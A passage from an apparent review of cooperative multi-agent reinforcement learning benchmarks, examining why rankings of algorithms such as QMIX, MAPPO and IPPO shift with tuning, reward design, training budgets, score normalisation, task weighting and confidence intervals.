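The two soft actor-critic methods clearly lead on MABrax. On the humanoid, where one agent controls nine joints and the other eight, MASAC scored twelve times as much as MAPPO. The order of MAPPO and IPPO varies by task. MAPPO scored more than twice as much as IPPO on the walker, but IPPO scored about a third more on the ant. Sable had the highest score on 34 of the study's 45 tasks, which also included RWARE, LBF and StarCraft-like battles. It led in every environment except MABrax.

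Continuous actions do not always favour soft actor-critic methods. The ranking is different in Spread, a continuous MPE task from the same study, where the researchers varied the number of agents. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Agents in Spread | Sable | HASAC | MASAC | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4.92 | −5.29 | −5.27 | −6.72 | −8.35 |
| 5 | −12.75 | −17.85 | −19.89 | −22.84 | −21.97 |
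| 10 | −36.93 | −49.71 | −51.01 | −41.83 | −42.08 |

HASAC and MASAC beat both PPO methods with three or five agents but fell behind with ten. All three tasks have the same continuous actions and the same kind of dense reward, so neither property can explain the reversal. It may occur because a critic that takes in every agent's observations and actions gets harder to train as the team grows, a problem Peng and colleagues found with MADDPG.

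Continuous actions also may not explain HASAC's lead over MAPPO on robot control. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that HASAC outperformed MAPPO, HAPPO and HATD3 (an off-policy method with deterministic actors) on ten Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks. But HASAC also scored higher than MAPPO on six of the eight SMAC maps, where actions are discrete. Off-policy methods learn more from each step, which better explains at least part of the lead. Mahjoub and colleagues estimate that their off-policy algorithms made about 15 times as many updates as the on-policy ones for the same number of steps. If Mahjoub and colleagues had given off-policy methods a tenth as many steps, as Papoudakis and colleagues did, MASAC and HASAC would have scored lower.

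PPO methods are also sensitive to their settings on these tasks. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same settings for HAPPO and MAPPO on each Multi-Agent MuJoCo task but changes them between tasks. The clipping range is 0.05 on some and 0.1 on others, and the number of passes over each batch varies from 5 to 15. Both clipping ranges are tighter than the 0.2 in the earlier example. A plausible reason is that the probability of an agent's action is the product of the probabilities for each joint it controls, so small changes compound. If the probability for each of nine joints rises by 2 per cent, the product rises by about 20 per cent.

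A ranking of poorly trained algorithms can mean very little. In the *MARLlib* table, the scores for the two-agent walker are 164 for HAPPO, 154 for MADDPG, 9 for IPPO, −4 for MAPPO and −8 for FACMAC. The best of the twelve algorithms, an independent version of TRPO, the trust-region method that PPO simplifies, reached 272. MAPPO's 2,483 on the MABrax walker isn't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that probably none of the algorithms in *MARLlib* learned to walk properly, which makes HAPPO's lead over MAPPO there weak evidence that it is the better algorithm.

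Newer papers don't give a single ranking, mostly because they compare different algorithms. *HCPO* (2025) tests its method on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, MPE and SMAC against HATRPO, HAPPO, A2PO and HAA2C. All four are on-policy, and the comparison omits HASAC, which had beaten HAPPO two years earlier. *MA-FPPO* (2026) uses SMAC and SMACv2 for discrete actions and MPE and Multi-Agent MuJoCo for continuous ones. Its algorithm learns from recorded data for a million updates before continuing in the simulator, so its training differs from that of methods that start from scratch. Its baselines vary by benchmark because earlier studies cover different benchmarks and some methods have no public code to fill the gaps. *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (October 2026) still uses only MPE and Multi-Agent MuJoCo for its continuous tests.

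## Why rankings change within StarCraft alone

SMAC is a useful control for the last two sections because its default reward is dense and its actions are discrete on every map. Its rankings still vary between studies, which suggests that these two properties are not the main factor in which algorithm wins. Between 2019 and 2021, different studies ranked QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO first, and one team made QMIX competitive again just by changing its settings.

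### From QMIX to PPO and back

Samvelyan and colleagues sorted the SMAC maps into Easy, Hard and Super-Hard by how well the algorithms of 2019 performed on them. QMIX won more than 95 per cent of its battles on all five Easy maps. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* then reported that QMIX beat IQL, VDN and COMA on SMAC in final performance and learning speed. The comparison did not include PPO.

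In late 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO did much better than QMIX on three difficult maps. On corridor, where six zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 zerglings, IPPO's median win rate after 10 million steps was 80 per cent. It won 60 per cent on 6h_vs_8z and 90 per cent on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. For comparison, they reported MAPPO results from an anonymous manuscript, which were 0, 9 and 80 per cent respectively. IPPO also did substantially worse on several hard maps when they gave its critic the full state. These results suggested that a centralised critic hurt performance.

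*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* attributes IPPO's success to clipping. Without any clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate instead didn't help. Clipping limits how much each agent's policy changes in an update, so its teammates' surroundings change more slowly. The paper describes its tuning as mild, but the network, batch size and number of passes over the data were chosen separately for each map.

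A few months later, Yu and colleagues reported that MAPPO won every battle on corridor. They compared MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX on 23 maps with six seeds, training each until it converged or reached 10 million steps. To make the comparison fair, they wrote their own version of QMIX and tuned it with a grid search as large as the one for PPO. The PPO methods did at least as well as QMIX on most maps. On the easier maps all three won close to 100 per cent of their battles, but on 6h_vs_8z MAPPO won 88 per cent and QMIX 9 per cent.

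At about the same time, *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) kept QMIX's mixing network but changed the settings and code around it. The table compares its results with those of Yu and colleagues on nine Hard and Super-Hard maps that both studies cover. Scores are median win percentages, and the last row gives each column's mean.

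| Map | IPPO (Yu and colleagues) | MAPPO (Yu and colleagues) | QMIX (Yu and colleagues) | QMIX, standard (Hu and colleagues) | QMIX, one tuned setting (Hu and colleagues) | QMIX, tuned per map (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 98.4 | 100 | 92.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 96.9 | 96.9 | 92.2 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 | 84 | 90 | 90 |
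| MMM2 | 86.7 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 3 | 75 | 93 |
| corridor | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 | 0 | 84 | 93 |
| Average | 89.4 | 93.7 | 73.5 | 57.9 | 94.3 | 97.3 |

QMIX's average on the same nine maps ranges from 58 to 97 per cent, depending on who ran it and how. That range is about twice as wide as the gap Yu and colleagues measured between MAPPO and QMIX. Results vary most on the Corridor map, where both QMIX and MAPPO have scored 0 in one set of results and 100 in another.

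The table doesn't show that QMIX is better than MAPPO, because Hu and colleagues compared their tuned QMIX only with related algorithms, not with MAPPO or IPPO. The fairest comparison across the two studies is probably MAPPO's 93.7 against QMIX's 94.3 under one tuned setting, which is effectively a tie. Even that comparison is rough, because the two teams used different code and summarised their runs differently.

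### The details that mattered

Several changes to QMIX concern how well it keeps up with new data. Hu and colleagues collected experience from eight copies of the game at once, which is faster than using one copy but leaves fewer rounds of learning for the same amount of data. If an episode lasts 100 steps, 10 million steps give 100,000 rounds with one copy and 12,500 with eight. QMIX normally uses the RMSProp optimiser. Switching to Adam, which also keeps a running average of recent gradients, raised the win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points. Training was also more stable with 5,000 episodes in the replay buffer than with 20,000, probably because a smaller buffer holds less outdated experience.

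Hu and colleagues also replaced QMIX's one-step targets with a mixture that looks further ahead:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\Big[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a} Q(h_{t+1},a)\Big]$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary one-step target. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, their usual value, a single update passes about 7 per cent of a reward back to an action five steps earlier. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.9 made QMIX perform worse, since long sums of rewards are noisy.

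Hu and colleagues phased out random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, which added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, both Super-Hard maps. Training collapsed when they extended the period to a million steps. The exploration schedule can therefore decide a result even when rewards are dense. A wider network (256 units instead of 64) added another 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

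PPO is just as sensitive to tuning. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO did better when they normalized the critic's targets, because returns grow a lot as a team improves. How they reused each batch of data mattered even more. Single-agent PPO often makes tens of passes over each batch and splits it into 32 or 64 minibatches. On SMAC, 15 passes led to poor policies, and using just four minibatches made MAPPO fail on every map in that test. They also recommend large batches and a clipping range below 0.2. A range of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but made the final win rates more consistent.

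The critic's input may explain the disagreement over centralised critics. SMAC's built-in global state omits agent-specific details, such as which actions an agent can currently take. Yu and colleagues found that a critic given only this state did worse on the harder maps, and that joining all the agents' observations together worked badly when there were many agents. They got their best results by combining the global state with the agent's own observation. If the centralised critic that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested lacked the agent's own observation, its poor scores are weak evidence against centralised critics in general.

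### Does a more flexible mixture help?

Researchers published several successors to QMIX that loosen its monotonicity condition, and each beat QMIX on SMAC in its inventors' experiments. Hu and colleagues noticed that the successors also used different optimisers, network sizes and targets. They therefore tuned all the algorithms on two maps with the same kind of search over settings, then tested them on the nine maps above and a predator-prey task. QMIX averaged 94.9 per cent, QPLEX 92.5 and VDN 91.2. LICA, which drops the condition altogether, averaged 29.2.

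Hu and colleagues conclude that the monotonicity condition, under which the team value never falls when one agent's value rises, helps in SMAC. The team's reward comes mostly from damage and kills, which can be credited to the units that caused them, so a good mixture never needs to break the condition. Enforcing it with non-negative weights therefore shrinks the search space by ruling out only bad solutions. Hu and colleagues tested this by removing the condition from two actor-critic methods that don't need it for choosing actions, and both did worse.

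The small gaps in this ranking deserve little weight. QMIX, for example, leads QPLEX by 2.4 points with five seeds. Equalising the conditions can also favour some algorithms over others. Hu and colleagues cut LICA's critic from about 30 million parameters to 389,000 to bring the networks to similar sizes, which may account for some of LICA's collapse.

### Steps, hours and memory

An algorithm's rank also depends on when training stops. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with RODE, a value-based method that gives agents roles and limits each role to some of the actions. On MMM2, MAPPO won 52 per cent of its battles and RODE won 90 per cent when both trained for the same number of steps. MAPPO won 91 per cent when it trained for up to 10 million steps. On corridor, MAPPO led by 94 per cent to 66 with the same number of steps as RODE. The RODE figures come from its inventors' paper, so the comparison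 also reflects differences in code.

These budgets count steps in the simulator. That makes sense if simulation takes most of the compute, but researchers usually pay for machine time, and the two measures can rank algorithms differently. On SMAX, which runs entirely on a graphics processor, *JaxMARL* reports an average training time of 10 minutes for PPO and 60 for Q-learning, so an hour is enough to train MAPPO with six seeds or QMIX with one. PPO can learn from a very large number of parallel games, but Q-learning cannot use as many because it needs many updates for each new step.

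Memory is also a constraint. A replay buffer stores every agent's observations, so it grows with team size. *JaxMARL* omits the two SMAX maps with more than ten units from its main comparison because the Q-learning buffers took up too much of the processor's memory.

Training time is an even less stable measure than steps, because it depends on the software. *MALib* (2021), which presents a library for training on many processors in parallel, reports how long QMIX takes to win 80 per cent of its battles. On the map 3m it took 300 seconds in *MALib* and 5,625 in PyMARL, the code that accompanied the original SMAC benchmark. On 8m the times were 500 and 12,375 seconds. These speed-ups of 19 to 25 times for the same algorithm are far larger than the sixfold difference between PPO and Q-learning on SMAX. A shorter training time in a results table may therefore reflect the implementation more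 than the algorithm.

### A policy that sees only the clock

The arguments so far assume that SMAC tests, as intended, how teams of agents react to partial information. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) checked this by training policies that saw only the agent's number and the current timestep. Such a policy can't react to the enemy and can only learn a sequence of moves to play back.

On four maps (bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 2s3z), a blindfolded MAPPO did as well as the normal version. On others, such as 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, it did much worse but still won often. Blindfolded QMIX learned to win on 2c_vs_64zg, where blindfolded MAPPO could not. The approach failed entirely on only four maps: corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

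This is because SMAC's battles always begin with the same units in nearly the same places, and little happens by chance. In a second test, Ellis and colleagues hid every feature of the state and observations from a network and trained it to predict QMIX's team value. Its typical error was below 12 per cent of the average value on all but one map. A high score on such maps shows that an algorithm can find a good sequence of moves, which is a narrower skill than coordinating under uncertainty. These maps also do little to separate algorithms. On the four where blindfolded MAPPO lost nothing, Yu and colleagues' MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX all won at least 88 per cent of battles.

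Besides randomising units and starting positions, SMACv2 gives units their true sight and attack ranges. The timestep-only policy no longer learned to win on any map. Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX for 10 million steps with three seeds. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO. It was far ahead on two Protoss maps (20 against 20, and 10 against 11), and on most others it reached a similar level in fewer steps. MAPPO was still improving at the end of training on several of the larger maps, so longer training might have changed the order. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, which suggests that a centralised critic adds little here.

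QMIX's lead may be partly due to the code. Ellis and colleagues used the QMIX implementation by Hu and colleagues, with the improvements described above, and a MAPPO implementation from a different research group. They chose the best settings they found for each, but with three seeds the smaller differences are uncertain.

QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several SMACv2 maps, particularly with 20 units a side. This agrees with Hu and colleagues but not with the 2025 benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues, where QPLEX learned to deliver shelves in the warehouse and QMIX did not. The difference in tasks may explain this. If QMIX's restriction suits battles where the reward can be divided up, a less restricted method like QPLEX would gain nothing there but could still gain elsewhere. However, the 2025 benchmark ran QMIX with library defaults, and Hu and colleagues improved QMIX by 36 points through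 settings alone, so settings are at least as plausible an explanation as reward density.

Ellis and colleagues also built a harder variant in which, once one agent has spotted an enemy, its teammates may be unable to see that enemy for the rest of the battle. Both QMIX and MAPPO struggled when only the first agent could see the enemy. QMIX's performance dropped less than MAPPO's from the version in which all agents could see it, which may mean that QMIX makes better use of the global state during training.

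### Q-learning without a replay buffer

SMAX looks like SMAC but differs in ways that could affect a ranking. Its scripted opponent is harder to exploit, and it lacks several unit types. It also splits the return evenly between damage and winning in every scenario. In SMAC, most of the reward on 27m_vs_30m comes from damage and kills, so a team that acts at random earns about half of the maximum return. Both rewards are dense, but SMAX puts more weight on winning large battles.

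*JaxMARL* found that PPO beat Q-learning on SMAX, and that MAPPO clearly beat IPPO, which it had not done in SMACv2. The following year, *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows et al., 2024) ranked a Q-learning method, PQN, first. PQN plays a short stretch of many games in parallel, updates the Q-network on that data using the same multi-step targets as Hu and colleagues, and then discards the data. It has neither a replay buffer nor a target network, and Q-learning can diverge without these safeguards. PQN prevents this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. Gallici and colleagues prove that layer normalisation, together with a mild penalty on large weights, makes learning converge if the network is wide enough.

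On nine SMAX maps with ten seeds, PQN combined with VDN's plain sum of the agents' values outperformed both MAPPO and QMIX. It learned to coordinate on even the hardest maps in about 10 minutes, whereas QMIX took an hour. It also needs no replay buffer, which can fill a typical 10-gigabyte graphics processor by itself when there are 20 or more agents.

VDN, which QMIX had beaten in the early StarCraft studies, came out ahead of it once the training procedure changed. PQN changes several things at once, and the StarCraft results don't show which mattered most. Gallici and colleagues tested some of the changes separately. On Atari games, which have a single agent, multi-step targets gave clearly better scores than one-step targets. In another test, adding a large replay buffer made training about six times slower and left the final score unchanged.

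PQN's lead may not extend to sparse rewards. On Atari, it fell short mainly in games that are hard to explore, and Gallici and colleagues attribute this to its simple epsilon-greedy exploration, which QMIX also uses.

More recent work adds new algorithms without settling the older dispute. *R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into roles by what they have seen and done, and gives each agent a bonus reward when knowing its role helps predict what it will do and see next. It reports win rates up to 20 per cent higher than those of earlier role-based methods, for example on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and the Protoss map with 10 against 11. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, Hu and colleagues gained 18 points just by widening QMIX's network. Sable also performed best in the StarCraft-like battles in its own study.

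### How large an effect has to be

Two teams that both tuned QMIX got averages 21 points apart on the same nine maps, and the standard and tuned versions in the study by Hu and colleagues were 36 points apart. So when the earlier sections compare scores from different studies, a gap of less than about 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100 is weak evidence that reward density or action space made the difference. If one study used default settings, that threshold should be closer to 40. These thresholds are only a rough guide because they come from one algorithm in one environment. On a single task, settings alone can produce a gap of 100 points between studies, as they did on the corridor map.

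Comparisons within one study need a smaller margin, provided that every algorithm had the same chance to be tuned. The clearest case is still the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which QMIX's win rate on 3m fell from 98 per cent to zero when only the reward changed. In the 2021 warehouse results, the gap between the successful and failing algorithms is also far too large to be explained by ordinary variation in tuning, although the unequal step allowance makes its cause less clear. QMIX's zeros in the 2025 benchmark are weaker evidence because they came from default settings.

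The evidence on action space is more borderline. On MABrax, MASAC's overall score was 22 points above MAPPO's after equal tuning, which probably reflects a real difference between the two algorithms on those robots. But the extra updates of the off-policy methods and the reversal in ten-agent Spread make it doubtful that continuous actions are the cause. The VMAS experiment by Bettini and colleagues could not isolate the effect of discretisation, however large the gap, because the learning rule changed along with the actions.

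## How scores become a ranking

Most of the comparisons so far are between two algorithms on one task or in one environment. To rank algorithms across a whole suite, a researcher also has to decide what to measure on each task, how to put warehouse deliveries and StarCraft damage on one scale, and how much each task should count. These decisions can change which algorithm comes first, even with the same training runs.

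### Return or win rate

Studies on SMAC usually report the percentage of battles won. Papoudakis and colleagues instead ranked algorithms by return, because that is what the algorithms learn to maximise, and gave win rates in an appendix. The two measures can disagree because SMAC's default reward includes points for damage and kills as well as for winning. On the corridor map, MAA2C reached a return of 8.97 without winning a battle. The table shows which of the nine algorithms did best on each of the study's five maps by each measure.

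| Map | Highest return | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | MAPPO (20.25) | MAPPO, IPPO, MAA2C and IA2C (100%) |
| 3s5z | MAPPO (20.39) | MAA2C (99%) |
| corridor | IA2C (18.59) | IPPO (82%) |
| MMM2 | VDN (18.49) | VDN and QMIX (89%) |
| 3s_vs_5z | IQL (21.15) | IPPO (72%) |

The leader changes on three of the five maps, but only between algorithms that were close. On 3s_vs_5z, for example, IPPO's win rate was 5 points above IQL's, with a confidence interval of ±43 points. A small gap in return can, however, come with a larger gap in win rate. On MMM2, MAPPO's return was 3 per cent below QMIX's (17.78 against 18.40), but it won 73 per cent of its battles, compared with 89 per cent for QMIX.

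When SMAC's reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, win rate and average return give the same information if no battles are drawn. For example, a team that wins 75 per cent of its battles has an average return of 0.5.

### Best score or average score

An algorithm's score also depends on when the researcher measures it. The scores quoted so far from the 2021 study are maximum returns, each from the best of 41 tests during training. Papoudakis and colleagues also report the average return over all 41 tests, which also reflects how fast the algorithm learned.

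In the MPE task Spread, QMIX had the highest maximum return of the nine algorithms, at −126.62, against −133.54 for MAPPO and −133.86 for IPPO. Its average return was the lowest of these three, at −154.70 against −149.26 for MAPPO and −149.89 for IPPO. QMIX apparently learned more slowly but reached a higher return. The average is hard to interpret, though, because each algorithm's 41 tests were spread evenly over its own training budget. QMIX was tested about every 50,000 steps and the PPO methods about every 500,000, so the PPO methods had ten times as much experience by the first test after training began.

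The maximum has a different flaw in that it picks out lucky tests. Suppose an algorithm's true return stays at 10 throughout training and each test measures it with a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 41 independent tests will average about 12.2. Averaging over five seeds before picking the best test, as Papoudakis and colleagues did, reduces this to about 11.

This bias can reverse a ranking. CURL and DER are single-agent algorithms tested on Atari games. CURL's published scores were the best of ten tests during training, which made it look better than DER. When Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) scored DER the same way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, its results were far above CURL's.

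One remedy is the absolute metric, which *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) adopts from earlier single-agent work. The researcher saves the best policy found during training and tests it again on many new episodes, so the luck that made the policy look best doesn't carry over to the new score.

### Putting tasks on one scale

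A return of 27 is excellent in RWARE and impossible in LBF, where the maximum is 1, so raw returns can't be averaged across environments. Papoudakis and colleagues rescale them with min-max normalisation. For algorithm $a$ on task $t$, the normalised score is

$$z_t^a = \frac{G_t^a - \min_b G_t^b}{\max_b G_t^b - \min_b G_t^b}$$

where $G_t^a$ is the algorithm's return and the minimum and maximum run over all the algorithms $b$ in the comparison. The best algorithm on a task always scores 1 and the worst always scores 0.

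The example below uses the maximum returns of three algorithms on four tasks from the 2021 study. The tasks illustrate the method and are not a fair sample of the study's 25. The PPO methods trained for ten times as many steps as QMIX. Tag is another name for Predator-Prey, and its label as a dense-reward task is debatable.

| Task | Reward | QMIX | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE Tag | Dense | 31.18 → 1.00 | 18.52 → 0.00 | 19.44 → 0.07 |
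| SMAC MMM2 | Dense | 18.40 → 1.00 | 17.78 → 0.91 | 11.37 → 0.00 |
| LBF 15x15-4p-5f | Sparse | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.93 |
| RWARE Small 4p | Sparse | 0.06 → 0.00 | 27.00 → 1.00 | 19.78 → 0.73 |
| **Average, dense tasks** | | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| **Average, sparse tasks** | | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| **Average, all four** | | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

IPPO's score in RWARE, for instance, is (19.78 − 0.06) / (27.00 − 0.06) = 0.73. Across all four tasks, the ranking is MAPPO, QMIX, IPPO. QMIX ranks first on the dense tasks alone and last on the sparse tasks alone.

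Normalisation hides how large the differences are. QMIX's lead over MAPPO on Tag is 12.66 points by maximum return but only 1.22 points by average return (15.00 against 13.78). QMIX's normalised score is 1.00 in both cases, and MAPPO's rises only from 0.00 to 0.13.

### How much each kind of task counts

A plain average gives every task the same weight, so the overall ranking depends on how many tasks of each kind the suite contains. Let $w$ be the share of the weight on dense tasks. QMIX's overall score is then $w$, since it scores 1 on the dense tasks and 0 on the sparse ones, and MAPPO's is $0.46w + (1-w)$. QMIX leads when

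$$w > 0.46w + 1 - w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w > \frac{1}{1.54} \approx 0.65$$

With two dense and two sparse tasks, $w$ is 0.5 and MAPPO leads. Dropping either sparse task would raise $w$ to two-thirds and put QMIX ahead, 0.67 to 0.64.

Real suites fall on both sides of this threshold. Apart from the matrix games, the 2021 study has nine tasks in its dense environments and ten in its sparse ones. A suite made of all 23 SMAC maps and the study's three RWARE tasks would put 88 per cent of the weight on dense tasks. The 65 per cent figure applies only to these four tasks, but other suites have the same problem. In the 2025 benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues, QMIX earned the highest rewards in PettingZoo, a collection of multi-agent games, and failed completely in RWARE, so its overall rank in that benchmark depends on how many tasks come from each.

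In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) discuss a way to set task weights without the researcher choosing them. It treats the weighting as a game in which one player picks algorithms and an opponent picks the task weights that make those algorithms look as bad as possible. The weights at the game's equilibrium can't put an algorithm first just because they happen to suit it. For the four tasks above, with the normalised scores held fixed, one equilibrium puts half the weight on Tag and half on RWARE. QMIX and MAPPO then tie at 0.50, and IPPO scores 0.40. A tie seems a reasonable summary of two algorithms that win on different tasks, though it's less useful to someone who has to choose one of them.

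### Which algorithms are in the comparison

Because the minimum and maximum come from the algorithms being compared, adding or removing one algorithm can change the scores of the others. COMA was one of the weakest algorithms in the 2021 study. Adding it to the example changes the average scores to 0.85 for MAPPO, 0.64 for IPPO, 0.56 for QMIX and almost zero for COMA. IPPO now ranks above QMIX, although the raw results of both are unchanged.

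The swap happens because COMA's low returns move the bottom of the scale down. On Tag, COMA's 8.72 replaces MAPPO's 18.52 as the zero point, and IPPO's score rises from 0.07 to 0.48. On MMM2, IPPO rises from 0 to 0.39. QMIX already scored 1 on both tasks, so it gains nothing there and only a little in LBF. With all nine algorithms in the study included, the averages are 0.77 for MAPPO, 0.60 for IPPO and 0.54 for QMIX. Dense tasks would need about 72 per cent of the weight for QMIX to overtake MAPPO.

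Fixed reference points avoid this. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a study of single agents that learn from recorded data, sets 0 at the return of a random policy and 1 at the average return in the recorded data, so adding an algorithm doesn't change the other scores. Some cooperative tasks have natural limits that would serve the same purpose, such as 0 and 1 in LBF. RWARE has no obvious maximum, so a researcher would have to choose one. A standard algorithm's score could also be the reference, but Jordan and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline can favour one algorithm over another.

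Action spaces create a harder problem, because some algorithms have no score on some tasks. The evaluation that Gorsane and colleagues describe starts from a table with one row per training run and one column per task, and every cell needs a score. Standard QMIX can't handle continuous actions, so its column for a continuous task would be empty. Omi and colleagues trained only five of their ten algorithms on tasks with discrete actions, so the other five have no scores on those tasks.

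Suppose a researcher adds a fifth task to the example, a robot-control task from MABrax, using the returns that Mahjoub and colleagues measured for MAPPO and IPPO. (The two studies used different training budgets, so this shows only the arithmetic.) Only these two algorithms have scores on the new task, so the higher score becomes 1 and the lower becomes 0. MAPPO did better on the walker, so adding that task lowers IPPO's average to 0.35. IPPO did better on the ant, so adding that task raises its average to 0.55. QMIX can't run on either task, so its average stays at 0.50 over the original four. It therefore ranks above IPPO if the researcher adds the walker and below IPPO if the researcher adds the ant.

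Giving QMIX a zero on the missing task doesn't help. Its average drops to 0.40, but its place relative to IPPO still depends on the robot, and the zero treats "cannot run" as "learned nothing". The researcher can instead drop QMIX or rank the algorithms only on tasks that all of them can run on, which excludes every continuous task. The researcher can also modify an algorithm so that it runs on every task, but the score then belongs to the modified version.

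Another approach is to count wins instead of putting scores on a common scale. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, describe methods that treat each task as a vote that ranks the algorithms by score. In the example, MAPPO beats IPPO on three of the four tasks, and QMIX ties two to two with each of them. Adding COMA can't change these head-to-head counts. But a vote ignores margins, so MAPPO's small defeat on MMM2 counts as much as its RWARE win of 27 deliveries to almost none.

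Lanctot and colleagues also tested Elo, the chess rating system, which converts wins and losses into ratings. A 400-point lead predicts about ten wins for every loss. In their experiments, Elo recovered rankings reliably from limited data. A newer voting-based method did about as well on synthetic data and significantly better on scores from Atari agents.

### Summarising many runs

Once every run has a normalised score, the researcher needs one number per algorithm, such as the mean or the median. A few extreme scores can dominate the mean. In an Atari example from Agarwal and colleagues, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game. Such outliers don't distort the median, but an algorithm can score zero on nearly half of the tasks without lowering its median.

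"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With four tasks and five seeds there are 20 scores, so the IQM is the mean of the middle ten. It varies less between repeated experiments than the median, so researchers need fewer runs to detect a real improvement.

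The case for the IQM is weaker with min-max scores, which can't exceed 1 and so have no extreme high values. The low scores it discards may be the important ones. An algorithm that scores 1 on three-quarters of the tasks and 0 on the rest has an IQM of 1.00, the same as an algorithm that scores 1 on every task. If a quarter of a suite has sparse rewards, QMIX could fail on all of those tasks and still have an IQM of 1.00. Jordan and colleagues prefer the mean for a similar reason, because a researcher looking for algorithms that work reliably on every task needs a measure that includes the worst results.

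A performance profile shows these failures directly. For each possible score, it plots the fraction of runs that did better. If QMIX's individual runs matched its averages in the example, half would score 1 and half 0, so its profile would be flat at one half.

The probability of improvement answers a different question, namely how likely a run of algorithm X is to beat a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task. For each task, the researcher compares every run of X with every run of Y and works out the share of these pairings that X wins, counting a tie as half a win. The probability of improvement is the average of these shares:

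$$P(X > Y) = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_M}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of tasks and $p_1$ to $p_M$ are X's shares on each of them.

The probability of improvement suits the all-or-nothing results that are common under sparse rewards. QPLEX's mean score of 86.67 in Overcooked's Cramped Room fits three runs of 260, 0 and 0 points. An algorithm that scored 80 in each of three runs would have a lower mean but win six of the nine pairings of runs, so the probability that QPLEX improves on it is only one-third. The measure doesn't account for the size of a win, so the mean is still useful to a researcher who cares about the occasional 260.

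### What a confidence interval over seeds covers

With five seeds per task, any of these numbers could have come out differently. Agarwal and colleagues recommend stratified bootstrap confidence intervals, which work as follows:

1. For each task, draw $N$ runs at random from the $N$ runs available, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the IQM, or another summary, from the drawn runs.
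3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of the results. What remains is the 95 per cent interval.

"Stratified" means that each draw samples $N$ runs separately from every task. Combining tasks makes the method workable with few seeds, because five runs of one task allow only 126 different draws, while four tasks with five runs each allow about 252 million.

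These intervals are still unreliable with few seeds. On 26 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found them accurate for the IQM with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Jordan and colleagues found that, when all tasks had equal weight, the intervals became trustworthy only at around 50 to 100 seeds per task. They ran eight algorithms on 14 simple single-agent tasks about 334,000 times each to learn the true averages, then checked how often intervals from small samples missed them. Their test is stricter because it uses the mean and requires the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once.

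Even a perfect interval of this kind describes only the tasks in the suite. Suppose the tasks were a random sample from some larger population. The uncertainty in an algorithm's average score would then have two parts:

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma_{task}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{seed}^2}{MN}$$

where $\sigma_{task}$ measures how much the algorithm's true score varies between tasks and $\sigma_{seed}$ how much its runs vary within a task. More seeds shrink only the second part. QMIX scored 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the example, so $\sigma_{task}$ is about 0.58, and the first part alone gives a standard error of 0.29. If $\sigma_{seed}$ were 0.1, the second part would contribute 0.02 with five seeds and 0.005 with 100. A bootstrap over seeds measures only this second part, so the interval would look very tight while the larger uncertainty remained.

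If we treat the scores in the example as exact, as if there were unlimited seeds, and draw four tasks with replacement from the original four, there are 256 equally likely draws. MAPPO has the higher average in 160 of them, QMIX in 72, and they tie in 24. The choice of tasks therefore puts QMIX ahead more than a quarter of the time, even with no randomness from seeds.

Agarwal and colleagues ran this kind of check on 55 Atari games. When they resampled the games as well as the runs, the intervals were much wider than when they resampled only the runs, because scores differ so much between easy and hard games.

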